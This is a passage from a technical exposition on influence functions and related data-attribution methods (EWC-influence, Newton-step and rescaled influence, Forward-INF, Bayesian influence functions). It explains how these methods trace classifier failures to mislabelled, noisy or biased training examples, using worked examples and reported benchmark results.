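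Predicted effects were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test example, which are the groups responsible for a failure. The two 4s illustrate a possible reason. Deleting both lowers the loss on the failure (half the squared error) by 1.28, but the influence function predicts a drop of 1.54. It underestimates how far the average moves, but it also doesn't account for the loss flattening as the prediction improves, and here the second error is larger.

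The good rankings aren't guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs for some groups. They could not explain why the estimates did so much better on real data than their theory guaranteed.

That more accurate approximation is the Newton step. It uses the curvature of the loss without the group, whereas the influence function uses the curvature with the group included. It gives the exact answer of 1.6 for the two 4s because the loss is quadratic. But it needs a separate matrix inversion for each group, and a group's estimate is no longer the sum of its examples' estimates, so the engineer can no longer use the simple ranking. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the Newton step's typical error when removing k random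 examples out of n grows like kd/n², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. With k and d fixed, doubling the training set cuts the error to about a quarter.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) offers a compromise that needs less computation. It takes a Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this means dividing each influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is a suitable version of the leverage. For the two 4s it gives 0.6 each and 1.2 together, which corrects the error for single deletions but not the interaction between them. On five image, text and sound tasks, with removals of 0.1% to 5% of the training data, the rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions usually gave estimates that were too small. The improvement was greatest when there were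 few examples relative to the number of parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data, which plainly counted against the correct prediction. Ordinary influence functions underestimated the effect of removing it, and the rescaled version was much closer. All these tests used logistic regression on fixed features, so they provide little evidence about networks whose features also change during training.

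Hu and colleagues tested an alternative that removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects, and repeats. The sets it found were more influential than those from a single ranking in a linear regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression and a small neural network trained on MNIST. It can still fail under amplification, because the most influential single example may not belong to the most influential set, and later steps can't undo its deletion. When many of the suspect images look alike, deleting examples in batches and rescoring after each batch is probably worth the extra computation for the engineer.

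### The same reversal without Bayes

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, propose the same reversal for ordinary trained models. They define two kinds of influence, which in the notation used here are:

- Train-to-test: the loss on F after training on D, minus the loss on F after training on D∖C.
- Test-to-train: the loss on C after training on D and F together, minus the loss on C after training on D.

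If the loss is the negative log-probability, replacing each posterior in r(C) with one trained model gives train-to-test influence. The same replacement in the first-order score gives test-to-train influence. The hypothesis is that the two influences are correlated. They aren't generally equal, because the test-to-train comparison keeps C in the training data for both models, whereas the exact Bayesian identity removes it. For the readings {0, 0, 0, 4}, train-to-test influence is +0.500 for the 4 and −0.389 for each 0, while test-to-train influence is +0.620 for the 4 and −0.180 for each 0.

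Influence functions give the same approximation for both quantities. It is −(1/n) times the product of the gradient of the loss on the test example, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, and the gradient of the loss on the training example. The matrix is symmetric, so swapping the two examples doesn't change the product. This proves symmetry for the approximation, but not for the effects measured by retraining the network.

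Ko and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis by retraining. For logistic regression, which has a single best solution, they measured the influence of individual training images on the ten test images with the highest loss. Individual effects in neural networks were too small to detect above the randomness of training, so for a small convolutional network they used 30 groups of training images, with the share of wrong labels ranging from 0% to 100% across the groups. Fashion-MNIST, in the middle column, is a set of small pictures of clothing.

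| Test | Correlation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single images | Pearson | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| | Spearman | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.807 |
| Convolutional network, groups | Pearson | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.855 |
| | Spearman | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.885 |

The logistic regression results support the reversal for single examples, though the Spearman figures are more relevant to an engineer who wants a ranking. Pearson correlations can be high because a few extreme images agree closely. Ko and colleagues attribute the lower Spearman values to the many images with nearly equal influence, whose order changes easily. That would matter little if the most responsible images still ranked highest.

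The network results are weaker evidence than they look. A group with entirely wrong labels should hurt predictions on clean test images, and learning from those test images should make the wrong labels fit worse. Both measures will therefore follow the share of wrong labels in each group, even if they disagree about which images within a group are responsible. The Pearson correlation on CIFAR-10 also depended on the number of test images, falling from 0.855 with 1,000 images to 0.692 with 50.

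Ko and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a method called Forward-INF. It takes a few gradient steps on the test examples, then records how the loss on each training example changes. By default, the steps increase the loss on the test examples, because a well-fitted test example has too small a gradient for the model to learn much from it. This reason applies less to a failure set, since misclassified examples usually have large gradients. The researchers found that steps in either direction worked about equally well.

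One experiment tested whether the method could find test images that had leaked into the training data. On CIFAR-10, Forward-INF ranked the leaked copy first every time, taking 0.3 minutes per test image. Influence functions ranked it first at most 45% of the time and took at least 10 minutes per image. But the experiment used only 20 test images, some of them for tuning, and an exact copy is unusually easy to find. A copy also supports the correct prediction, so finding copies doesn't show that the method can find training examples that conflict with the correct prediction when the model fails.

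Forward-INF has no penalty to protect what the model learned from the rest of its data. Ko and colleagues suggest adding a defence against catastrophic forgetting as future work. Tanno and colleagues had already built one into their version by using EWC for the update.

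## Ways of approximating the model after learning from its failures

The first-order score compares how well the model fits a training example under p(θ|D) and under p(θ|D,F). Training a neural network produces a single setting of the parameters, θ̂, rather than either distribution, so the engineer has to approximate p(θ|D,F). They can take one gradient step from θ̂, run a penalised update to its optimum, restrict the update to some of the layers, or sample many parameter settings near θ̂.

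The averaging model with readings {0, 0, 0, 4} and a failure at 0 has a known exact posterior, so it can be used to check these approximations. Learning from the failure moves the mean from 1 to 0.8.

### A single step

The cheapest option moves the parameters once, in a direction that makes the failures' correct labels more probable:

θ̂₊ = θ̂ + γ J⁻¹ ∇log p(F|θ̂)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, γ is the step size and J is the Fisher information. Multiplying by J⁻¹ makes this a natural-gradient step, which moves the parameters further in directions that the training data constrain weakly. If log p(z|θ) also changes in a straight line between θ̂ and θ̂₊, the score of a training example z is

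r̃(z) = −γ ∇log p(F|θ̂)ᵀ J⁻¹ ∇log p(z|θ̂)

In the averaging model, J is 1 and the gradients at θ̂ = 1 are −1 for the failure, +3 for the 4 and −1 for each 0. A step size of 1/N, or 1/4, moves the estimate to 0.75, slightly too far. The scores are +0.75 for the 4 and −0.25 for each 0.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, arrived at the same product from the other side. They asked how the loss L on a test example would change if a training example z received a little extra weight in training. Their answer, the linear influence function, is

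I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing z amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. Tanno and colleagues show that their score reduces to this formula when F is a single example, γ is 1 and J stands in for H. (They say that the two have opposite signs. But if L is −log p, the minus signs cancel and both are positive for a harmful example.) The value of γ doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every score equally.

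The inverse matrix H⁻¹ in this formula can change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s and measured how the training images influenced its prediction on a test image of a 7. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 appeared harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative dot product, and the sign of the influence depended only on the labels. With H⁻¹ restored, many of the harmful images were 7s. One of them differed so much from the test image under the model that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

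Forming and inverting the Hessian H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters, which is too many for a large network. Koh and Liang instead compute the vector H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once, then take its dot product with each training gradient. They find the vector either by conjugate gradients, which solve an equivalent minimisation problem iteratively, or by a random recursion that uses one training example at a time. Both methods need only products of H with a vector, and for a single example each product takes about as much computation as a gradient.

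They tested the estimates on a misclassified digit, using logistic regression on all ten MNIST classes. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The random recursion was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps, which is fewer steps in total than the number of training images (55,000).

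The derivation of that result assumes a strictly convex loss and parameters at its minimum, and a network usually satisfies neither condition. Its H can have negative eigenvalues, so using the inverse may give a step in the wrong direction. Koh and Liang handle this by replacing the loss with a convex quadratic approximation around the trained parameters. For a convolutional network, they checked the estimates for the 100 most influential images by removing each one and continuing to train from θ̂ for 30,000 steps. This tests whether the estimate predicts changes near the existing model, not the result of retraining from a new random start.

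### Running the update to its optimum

EWC-influence, the method that Tanno and colleagues propose, replaces the single step with a full EWC update on the failures. With the prior term set to zero, the update maximises

log p(F|θ) − (N/2) (θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂)

The result is the failure-updated model, with parameters θ̂₊. The score is the drop in the log-probability of each training label:

r̃(z) = log p(z|θ̂) − log p(z|θ̂₊)

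In the averaging model, the optimum equals the exact posterior mean, 0.8. The score is 5.12 − 4.50 = +0.62 for the example with value 4 and 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 for each example with value 0.

Setting the gradient of the objective to zero shows how this relates to the linear method:

θ = θ̂ + N⁻¹ J⁻¹ ∇log p(F|θ)

The unknown θ appears on both sides of the equation, so one way to solve it is to put a guess into the right-hand side, compute a new θ and repeat. If the first guess is θ̂, the first iteration is exactly the natural-gradient step with γ = 1/N. In the averaging model, the estimate goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.8125 and 0.797, approaching 0.8. The linear influence function stops after the first iteration and also assumes that log p(z|θ) is linear in θ.

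With eight failures at 0 instead of one, the single step moves the estimate to −1, which is outside the range of the data, while the EWC optimum is 1/3. Repeating the step would increase the error, because each correction is larger than the last. Tanno and colleagues avoid this by maximising the objective with stochastic gradient descent. Their failure sets are much smaller than their training sets, but the single step can still overshoot in a network if J is small in a direction where the failures have large gradients.

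The straight-line assumption matters most for memorised examples. Suppose a two-class network has memorised a 7 mislabelled as a 1 and gives that label a probability of 0.99. If the update lowers the label's log-odds by 5, its probability falls to 0.40 and the EWC-influence score is log(0.99/0.40), or 0.91. The linear method multiplies the same change in log-odds by the slope of the log-probability at θ̂, 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and gives 0.05. Other training examples with larger slopes could easily rank above the mislabelled one. EWC-influence has this advantage only if the update moves the network far enough to lower the memorised label's probability substantially.

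The EWC-influence scores for the whole training set add up to the total loss of fit to D. If θ̂ fits the training data as well as possible, that total cannot be negative, so any update that changes the fit gives some examples positive scores. Tanno and colleagues' algorithm returns every example with a positive score as a cause of the failures, so it will return some examples even when the real cause is a poor choice of model.

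### How long the methods take

EWC-influence needs one update on the failures and then two predictions for each training example. Tanno and colleagues timed it on a single Tesla K80 graphics card against two versions of linear influence, one using gradient descent and the other the random recursion. They also timed SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019 to estimate how the course of training would have differed without each example. The times in seconds are:

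| Method | MNIST, swapped labels | MNIST, random noise | MNIST, adversarial images | CIFAR-10, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC-influence | 9.8 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 496 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 11.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 996 |
| Linear, random recursion | 16.4 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 1,322 |
| SGD-influence | 185 | 188 | 177 | 8,301 |

On CIFAR-10, with a 50-layer network, EWC-influence took about half as long as the faster linear version. The two other CIFAR-10 experiments gave similar results. On MNIST, EWC-influence had no consistent advantage over linear influence, and with adversarial images it was the slowest of the three quick methods.

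These times are for each method's best settings, which Tanno and colleagues chose by how well the repaired model did on the failures. They wrote their own versions of linear influence, so a better implementation might close some of the gap with that method. Implementation is much less likely to explain the gap with SGD-influence, because they used its public code.

### What EWC-influence leaves out

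Tanno and colleagues call EWC-influence "arguably more accurate" than linear influence because it uses the optimum of the objective. That follows if both methods use the same matrix J, but in the experiments the linear versions used products of the full matrix, while EWC-influence kept only the diagonal to save memory. The experiments therefore compared one step using a better matrix with many steps using a worse one, and we can't tell from the mathematics alone which should perform better.

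The MNIST classifier has four convolutional layers and about 66,000 parameters, so its full Fisher matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. Storing them in single precision would take about 17 gigabytes, more than the card's 12 gigabytes of memory.

But a diagonal matrix can bring back the problem that Koh and Liang found when they left out H⁻¹. Suppose all the failures are 7s in their logistic regression on raw pixels. A diagonal J with positive entries rescales each pixel's contribution without changing its sign, so for every image the update either raises the model's predicted probability of "7" or leaves it unchanged. Every training image labelled 1 then gets a score of zero or above, and every one labelled 7 gets a score of zero or below. Flagging all the positive scores would flag nearly all the 1s. The ranking may still be useful, since a 7 mislabelled as a 1 closely resembles the failures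 and should come near the top.

This argument doesn't transfer directly to Tanno and colleagues' experiments, which used networks with many layers and pixel values centred on zero. But it does suggest that the order of the scores is more reliable than their signs.

The approximation also uses the empirical Fisher matrix, which gives the most weight to badly fitted examples. In the averaging model, the true value of J is 1. The empirical value is the average of the squared gradients, (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, three quarters of which comes from the 4. The update then moves the mean only to 0.923, and the scores shrink to +0.234 for the 4 and −0.074 for each 0. With one parameter the ranking stays the same, but with many parameters it could change.

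Tanno and colleagues set the prior term λ to zero to make the comparison with linear influence fair. Without a prior, the update can freely change any weight whose Fisher value is zero. If the failures activate a unit that no training image activates, the update can fit the failures by changing the weights that lead out of that unit. Since those weights don't affect the network's outputs on the training images, such changes leave every score at zero, and the failures seem to have no cause in the training data. A small positive λ would discourage such changes.

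Early stopping also limits the update. Tanno and colleagues set aside 10% of the query failures and stopped training when performance on them had not improved for five epochs (passes through the remaining failures). This guards against fitting quirks of individual failures, but the scores may come from a point short of the optimum.

Finally, EWC-influence has a Bayesian derivation but ignores uncertainty in the parameters, since it compares only two single settings of them, θ̂ and θ̂₊. With full posteriors, the first-order score is +0.595 for the 4 and −0.205 for each 0, in both cases 0.025 below the EWC-influence score. The scores are lower because learning from the failure also narrows the posterior, from a variance of 0.25 to 0.20, which slightly improves the expected fit to every reading. The shift is the same for all readings here because their losses have the same curvature. In a network,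 the curvature varies between examples, so leaving out the uncertainty could change the ranking.

### Updating some of the layers, or using a clean dataset

The engineer can also apply the EWC update to selected layers and freeze the rest. In Bayesian terms, freezing a layer treats its weights as known exactly, which is like giving them an infinite EWC penalty. Updating fewer weights takes less compute and is less likely to overfit a small set of new data. It may also make the full Fisher matrix small enough to use. The last layer of the MNIST classifier above has 650 parameters, so its full matrix would have only 422,500 entries, and the engineer would not need to drop the off-diagonal ones.

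However, the scores can reflect only conflicts that the chosen layers can express. If training on mislabelled 7s made an early layer discard information about the crossbar that distinguishes some 7s from 1s, updating the last layer cannot restore it. The model still misclassifies the failures, the training images' probabilities barely change, and the mislabelled images get small scores.

*Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a clean dataset to help identify harmful training examples, whereas Tanno and colleagues use only the failures. If a clean dataset replaces the failures in the update, the score measures whether an example harms the model's predictions in general, rather than whether it contributed to those failures. Suppose the clean set in the averaging model is {0, 0, 0, 4}, the same mixture as the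 training data. Its gradients at θ̂ = 1 add up to zero, so every linear score is zero, even though the 4 makes the model worse at predicting 0s. If an engineer wants to explain one kind of failure, the clean set should therefore contain mostly examples of that kind.

Using a clean set has advantages for finding bad data of any kind. The method doesn't depend on a handful of errors, and the correctly classified images help keep the update from improving accuracy on one class while reducing it on another. Huang and colleagues report that their method identifies harmful data better than the baselines. They also report better repairs from a further step that recovers useful information from the flagged examples. However, clean, correctly labelled data is useful in itself, so a comparison with a method that sees only failures partly measures the benefit of having more such data.

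### Sampling near the trained model

The posterior covariance offers a route that needs no update on the failures. To see how, let the failures enter gradually, with a weight t between 0 and 1:

p_t(θ) ∝ p(θ|D) p(F|θ)ᵗ

At t = 0 this is p(θ|D), and at t = 1 it is p(θ|D,F). Write E_t for an average over p_t. Differentiating the average log-probability of a training example z gives

d/dt E_t[log p(z|θ)] = E_t[log p(z|θ) log p(F|θ)] − E_t[log p(z|θ)] E_t[log p(F|θ)]

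The right-hand side is the covariance of log p(z|θ) and log p(F|θ) under p_t. Following the slope at t = 0 all the way to t = 1 approximates the change in the average. The first-order score is minus that change, so

r̂(z) ≈ −Cov(log p(F|θ), log p(z|θ)) under p(θ|D)

Losses are negative log-probabilities, and the two minus signs cancel, so this is also minus the covariance of the losses. If the parameter settings that fit the failures better tend to fit z worse, the covariance is negative and z gets a positive score.

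In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this covariance by changing the weight of the training example instead of the weight of the failures. They call it the Bayesian influence function. Covariance is symmetric, so both derivations give the same number. Ko and colleagues' reversal is therefore exact at first order for a Bayesian model, whatever the size of the network.

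For a Gaussian posterior, the leading term of the covariance is the linear influence function. The next term involves the curvature of the two losses. In the averaging model, this second term subtracts 0.031 from each linear score, giving +0.719 for the 4 and −0.281 for each 0. The table compares all the methods, first with one failure at 0 and then with eight. In the table, EWC-influence and the linear method use the true Fisher value, 1.

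| Method | The 4, one failure | Each 0, one failure | The 4, eight failures | Each 0, eight failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | +0.368 | −0.299 | +1.23 | −0.71 |
| First-order score, full posteriors | +0.595 | −0.205 | +2.14 | −0.53 |
| EWC-influence | +0.620 | −0.180 | +2.22 | −0.44 |
| Linear influence, step 1/N | +0.750 | −0.250 | +6.00 | −2.00 |
| Posterior covariance | +0.719 | −0.281 | +5.75 | −2.25 |

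Every method gets the signs and the order right. With eight failures, the linear and covariance scores are eight times as large as before, but the exact scores grow much less. The model learns less from each further failure at 0 because it has already learned from the others, and only the exact scores, the first-order scores and EWC-influence account for this. The covariance includes uncertainty but extrapolates from the original posterior, while EWC-influence follows the update further but ignores uncertainty. The extrapolation would distort a ranking if some failures were easy to correct and others were not, because the contributions of the easy ones would not shrink.

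### Drawing the samples

A network's posterior may spread over many distant settings of the weights, and no practical sampler can cover them all, so Kreer and colleagues sample only near θ̂. They replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on θ̂, whose precision (written g here) controls how far the samples can move from θ̂. The covariance under this restricted posterior is the local Bayesian influence function. Its leading term is the linear influence function with gI added to H, where I is the identity matrix and H is now the sum of the second derivatives instead of the average. Adding gI is a form of damping, the usual remedy when H has no inverse.

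Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws the samples. At each step, the algorithm computes the training gradient on a random batch, adds a pull towards θ̂, moves the weights a short distance and adds random noise. It then records the losses on the training and test examples. It computes the covariances from this record without inverting a matrix, and it works for any differentiable network. Because the sampling doesn't depend on F, one run can also score several failure sets if the engineer records the losses on all of them.

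The number of samples limits what the method can detect. In the averaging model, estimating the score of the 4 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 440 independent draws from p(θ|D), while the first-order score would take about 1,700 from each posterior. But most training examples are only weakly connected to a given failure. With 400 independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of 0.05, so about 1,100 of 50,000 unrelated images would have a correlation above 0.1 by chance. Successive samples from a chain resemble each other, so the real noise is probably worse.

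A second difficulty is deciding which posterior to sample. Kreer and colleagues tune both g and the weight of the data. In their CIFAR-10 tests, they weighted the 47,500 training images as if there were only 200, and set g to 10,000. The pull towards θ̂ then outweighs the data in any direction where the average curvature per image is below 50. A neural network's loss is almost flat in many directions, and in those directions the samples reflect the chosen Gaussian more than the training data. If the pull dominated everywhere, the leading term would reduce to the dot product of the two gradients, the simplification that failed in Koh and Liang's test. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose these settings, which partly define what they measure.

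### Retraining tests of the sampling method

To test the scores, Kreer and colleagues retrained networks on random subsets of the training data and compared the actual losses on test examples with the losses the scores predicted. They measured the agreement with a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. Their main baseline was EK-FAC, a version of the linear influence function that approximates the curvature matrix one layer at a time, splitting each layer's part into two smaller factors that are easier to invert. They also included GradSim, the plain dot product of gradients, and TRAK, which compares gradients after compressing them at random.

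On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues used a network with about two million parameters, 10,000 test images and 100 retrainings, and repeated the whole experiment five times. The local Bayesian influence function matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones. Both beat GradSim and TRAK, though they note that averaging TRAK over several trained models might have improved it. The advantage over GradSim suggests that the samples captured some information about the shape of the loss, despite the strong pull towards θ̂.

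The correlations varied considerably between the five repeats, while the methods agreed with one another within each repeat. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the measure is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effect of individual training examples. Their formula, as written, also ranks the test images within each retrained model and then averages over models, so a method can do well partly by predicting which test images are hard. An engineer tracing a failure instead needs to know how the loss on that failure changes from one training set to another.

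The result on text was worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages. After a wide search over settings, the local Bayesian influence function's best correlation was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, with standard deviations all between 0.10 and 0.13. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the results were stable across many settings as long as the sampler had converged. Kreer and colleagues attribute the result on text to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap, but they have not yet shown this.

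The methods can also disagree about the sign of an influence. For a photograph of a lemon, the local Bayesian influence function rated training images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, since images of oranges could help a network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. This is plausible, but an engineer deciding whether to delete those images needs to know which effect is larger.

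Which method is faster depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the sampling method took about five times as long as EK-FAC. On the largest Pythia models tested, it was about a hundred times faster at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries, with similar peak GPU memory. EK-FAC spends most of its time preparing the curvature factors, which also take up 41 gibibytes of disk space for the model with 2.8 billion parameters. That preparation is worthwhile only when computing many scores. Kreer and colleagues did no retraining at this scale, so there is no evidence that the sampling method's faster scores are accurate there.

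They also didn't test EWC-influence. Tracing a failure usually means scoring the entire training set for one small failure set. For 50,000 images, EWC-influence needs 100,000 predictions after the update. The sampling method, with the 400 draws that Kreer and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, needs 20 million predictions, plus the training steps that produce the draws.

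## Mislabelled examples, outliers and selection-biased samples

A high score from any of these methods shows that a training example conflicts with the failures, but not why. An image near the top of the ranking may be mislabelled or damaged, or there may be nothing wrong with it.

A mislabelled example pairs an ordinary input with the wrong label. An outlier has an input unlike the rest of the data, such as an image of a digit obscured by random specks, though its label may well be right. Both can count as defective examples, and an engineer could in principle spot either by looking at it. A selection-biased sample contains groups in different proportions from those in the data the model is used on. Every example in it may be correct, so nobody can spot the bias by looking at individual examples.

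### How resemblance and labels combine

A first-order score depends on whether the model treats a training example and a failure as similar, and on whether their labels pull its predictions in opposite directions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, derive this factorisation for a broad family of influence estimates. It is simplest for a softmax classifier whose last layer takes one plain gradient step on a single failure f. The score of a training example z is then

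r̃(z) = −γ k(f,z) Σ over classes c of a_c(f) a_c(z)

Here γ is the step size and k(f,z) is the dot product of the two images' input features to the last layer. For each class c, a_c is 1 − p if c is the recorded label and −p otherwise, where p is the model's predicted probability for c.

Suppose the model fails on an image of a 7, assigning a probability of 0.9 to "1" and 0.1 to "7". The table shows the scores of five invented training images, with γ set to 1.

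| Training image | Recorded label | Model's probabilities | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 with the wrong label | 1 | 0.6 for 1, 0.4 for 7 | 1 | +0.72 |
| A 7 with the right label | 7 | 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 1 | 1 | −0.72 |
| A genuine 1 that looks like a 7 | 1 | 0.6 for 1, 0.4 for 7 | 1 | +0.72 |
| A 4 with the wrong label | 9 | 0.6 for 9, 0.4 for 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A 7 covered in noise | 7 | 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |

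Although the 4 is mislabelled, it has no bearing on this failure, because its label disagreement concerns other classes. The noisy 7 shares few features with the failure, and its small effect is helpful. The genuine 1 gets exactly the same score as the mislabelled 7. Both train the model to output "1" for that shape, and the formula does not distinguish an annotator's mistake from a correct but ambiguous example.

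Li and colleagues tried two methods that drop the label terms and rank images by similarity alone. On CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, both methods found wrong labels at about the same rate as random picking.

### Finding swapped labels

Tanno and colleagues planted defects in the training data so that they knew which images were faulty. They trained the small convolutional network on 3,000 MNIST images and a 50-layer ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They collected the failures from each dataset's 10,000 test images and used half of those failures as queries.

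The first experiment swapped labels (between cats and dogs, for instance, on CIFAR-10) and kept a running count of the mislabelled images down each method's ranking. Over five runs, EWC-influence found wrong labels earlier than linear influence or SGD-influence, and its curve came closest to that of a perfect ranking.

Early stopping probably helped. The networks stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs. Networks tend to learn wrong labels late, so stopping early leaves fewer of them memorised, and memorised labels tend to get scores that are too small. A network trained until it had memorised every label would be a harder test.

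Tanno and colleagues also tested whether deleting the images they found improves the model. They deleted images in order of score and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. Every method beat random deletion, and deleting by EWC-influence gave the largest rise in accuracy on the failures without reducing accuracy on the other test images.

On MNIST, after about 1,000 deletions, all the methods outperformed a model fine-tuned on data with every swapped label removed. Tanno and colleagues conclude that the original data contained other harmful examples, which is plausible because MNIST has some genuine labelling errors and many ambiguous digits. But the comparison favours the ranked methods, because their deletions were selected to correct failures of this kind, while the swapped labels were removed from the reference model's data without regard to any failures.

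### How many failures the method needs

An engineer with a newly deployed model may have only a few failures, so the test with about 20 MNIST queries is especially relevant. Tanno and colleagues shrank the query set to that size in steps, each time deleting every training image with a positive score. (The appendix misprints this rule as r̃(z) < 0.)

Precision is the share of deleted images that were mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled images that were deleted. As the query set shrank, all the methods declined gradually, and EWC-influence had the best precision, recall and accuracy on held-out failures. Its accuracy on the originally correct digits fell more steeply but was still no worse than that of the other methods.

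Early stopping may explain part of that loss. With 20 failures, only two images are held back to decide when to stop, so the stopping point depends largely on luck. An update that runs too long on the other 18 would fit their quirks, and training images that conflict with those quirks would then get positive scores. With so few failures, it would be better to fix the number of steps in advance or average the scores over several splits.

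The 20 failures also came from a dataset in which the experimenters had concentrated the errors in a few pairs of classes. If 20 failures had a dozen unrelated causes, the method would have much less evidence about each cause.

### Wrong labels in harder datasets

Wrong labels are relatively easy to find in MNIST because most digits of one class look alike. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of mislabelled MNIST images with a false-positive rate below 1%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher influence scores on average than correctly labelled ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped much more than on MNIST. The paper suggests that the likely reasons are limited training data, a more complex model, and an approximation that used only the last layer's curvature.

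Even the MNIST figures are less impressive than they seem. Suppose that 100 labels in a set of 10,000 are wrong. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the correct labels would return 90 wrong labels and 99 correct ones. Experimenters usually corrupt much more than 1% of the labels, so precision looks better than it would on a carefully labelled dataset.

Li and colleagues provide a more demanding test than MNIST. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, gave 5% to 40% of them random wrong labels, and scored each image by its effect on 5,000 trusted images. They varied both the influence method and the quantity whose change it estimated:

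- The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class.
- The target logit is the network's raw output score for that class, before softmax.
- The hard margin is that raw score minus the highest score of any other class.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of the whole ranking, when 20% of the labels were wrong. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.2.

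| Method | Loss | Target logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

TracIn adds up gradient products like GradSim's over copies of the network saved during training, and LiSSA is Koh and Liang's random recursion.

The responsibility score uses log-probabilities, so it corresponds to the loss column, which was never clearly the best. This weakness may matter less when the queries are failures. If the model gives a trusted image's correct class a probability of 0.99, the term a_c is only 0.01, so the loss-based score depends almost entirely on the few trusted images that the model fits badly. For a failure with a probability of 0.1, a_c is 0.9. A failure set contains no well-fitted images, so the contributions are much more even. Li and colleagues didn't test this or include EWC-influence.

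Their results also show that the top of a ranking is a poor guide to the rest. With the target logit, 99.5% of the examples in GradSim's top 1% had wrong labels, yet its ranking as a whole was the worst of the nine. Tanno and colleagues print the 16 highest-scoring images, which give readers almost no information about the image ranked thousandth.

Li and colleagues then deleted the top 10% of images and retrained. Overall test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points for TracIn with the target logit, 1.06 points for TracIn with the loss, and 2.21 points for LiSSA with the hard margin. Deleting a random 10% lowered overall test accuracy.

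### Noise that does little harm

In their second experiment, Tanno and colleagues added noise to training images and left the labels unchanged. They corrupted 30% of the images in each of four classes per dataset (1, 6, 7 and 9 in MNIST, and planes, birds, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10), so about 12% of each training set was noisy. The MNIST images got salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels fully black or white, and the CIFAR-10 images got Gaussian noise. The query failures were half of the misclassified test images from the same four classes.

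EWC-influence mostly left the noisy images out of its top 1,000 on MNIST and its top 20,000 on CIFAR-10. A random 1,000 MNIST images would have included about 120 of them. Deleting the images EWC-influence selected repaired more failures than deleting those chosen by the other methods, but deleting all the noisy images repaired few. The noise was therefore a poor explanation for the failures, though an engineer inspecting the data would probably have blamed it first.

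A detector that looks only for unusual training examples might confuse outliers with mislabelled examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes both as typically having high self-influence, which means that an example has a large effect on its own loss.

The deletion result is good evidence that the noise did little harm, but the ranking is weaker evidence that EWC-influence can identify harmless noise. A noisy 7 still has the label 7. If the failures include many 7s, the update makes the model more likely to answer "7", and it then tends to fit images with that label better whether or not they are noisy, so they rank low because of their class. The exception would be a 7 that resembles a misclassified 1, since both classes were among the four. To show that the ranking reflects the noise itself, Tanno and colleagues would need to compare noisy images with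 clean images of the same class.

The 16 highest-scoring images in each dataset all came from classes that had received no noise. Many were correctly labelled but ambiguous, such as misshapen digits and close-up views of vehicles. One was a real MNIST error, a 3 labelled as a 5, which other researchers had already found.

It isn't obvious why a mislabelled 3 would cause failures on 1s, 6s, 7s and 9s. Perhaps some of the failures were 9s that the model took for 5s. But a badly fitted image also has a large a_c, so almost any update changes its probability a lot. Some images may score highly because they are hard to fit, and be only loosely connected to the failures.

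### Altered images with wrong labels

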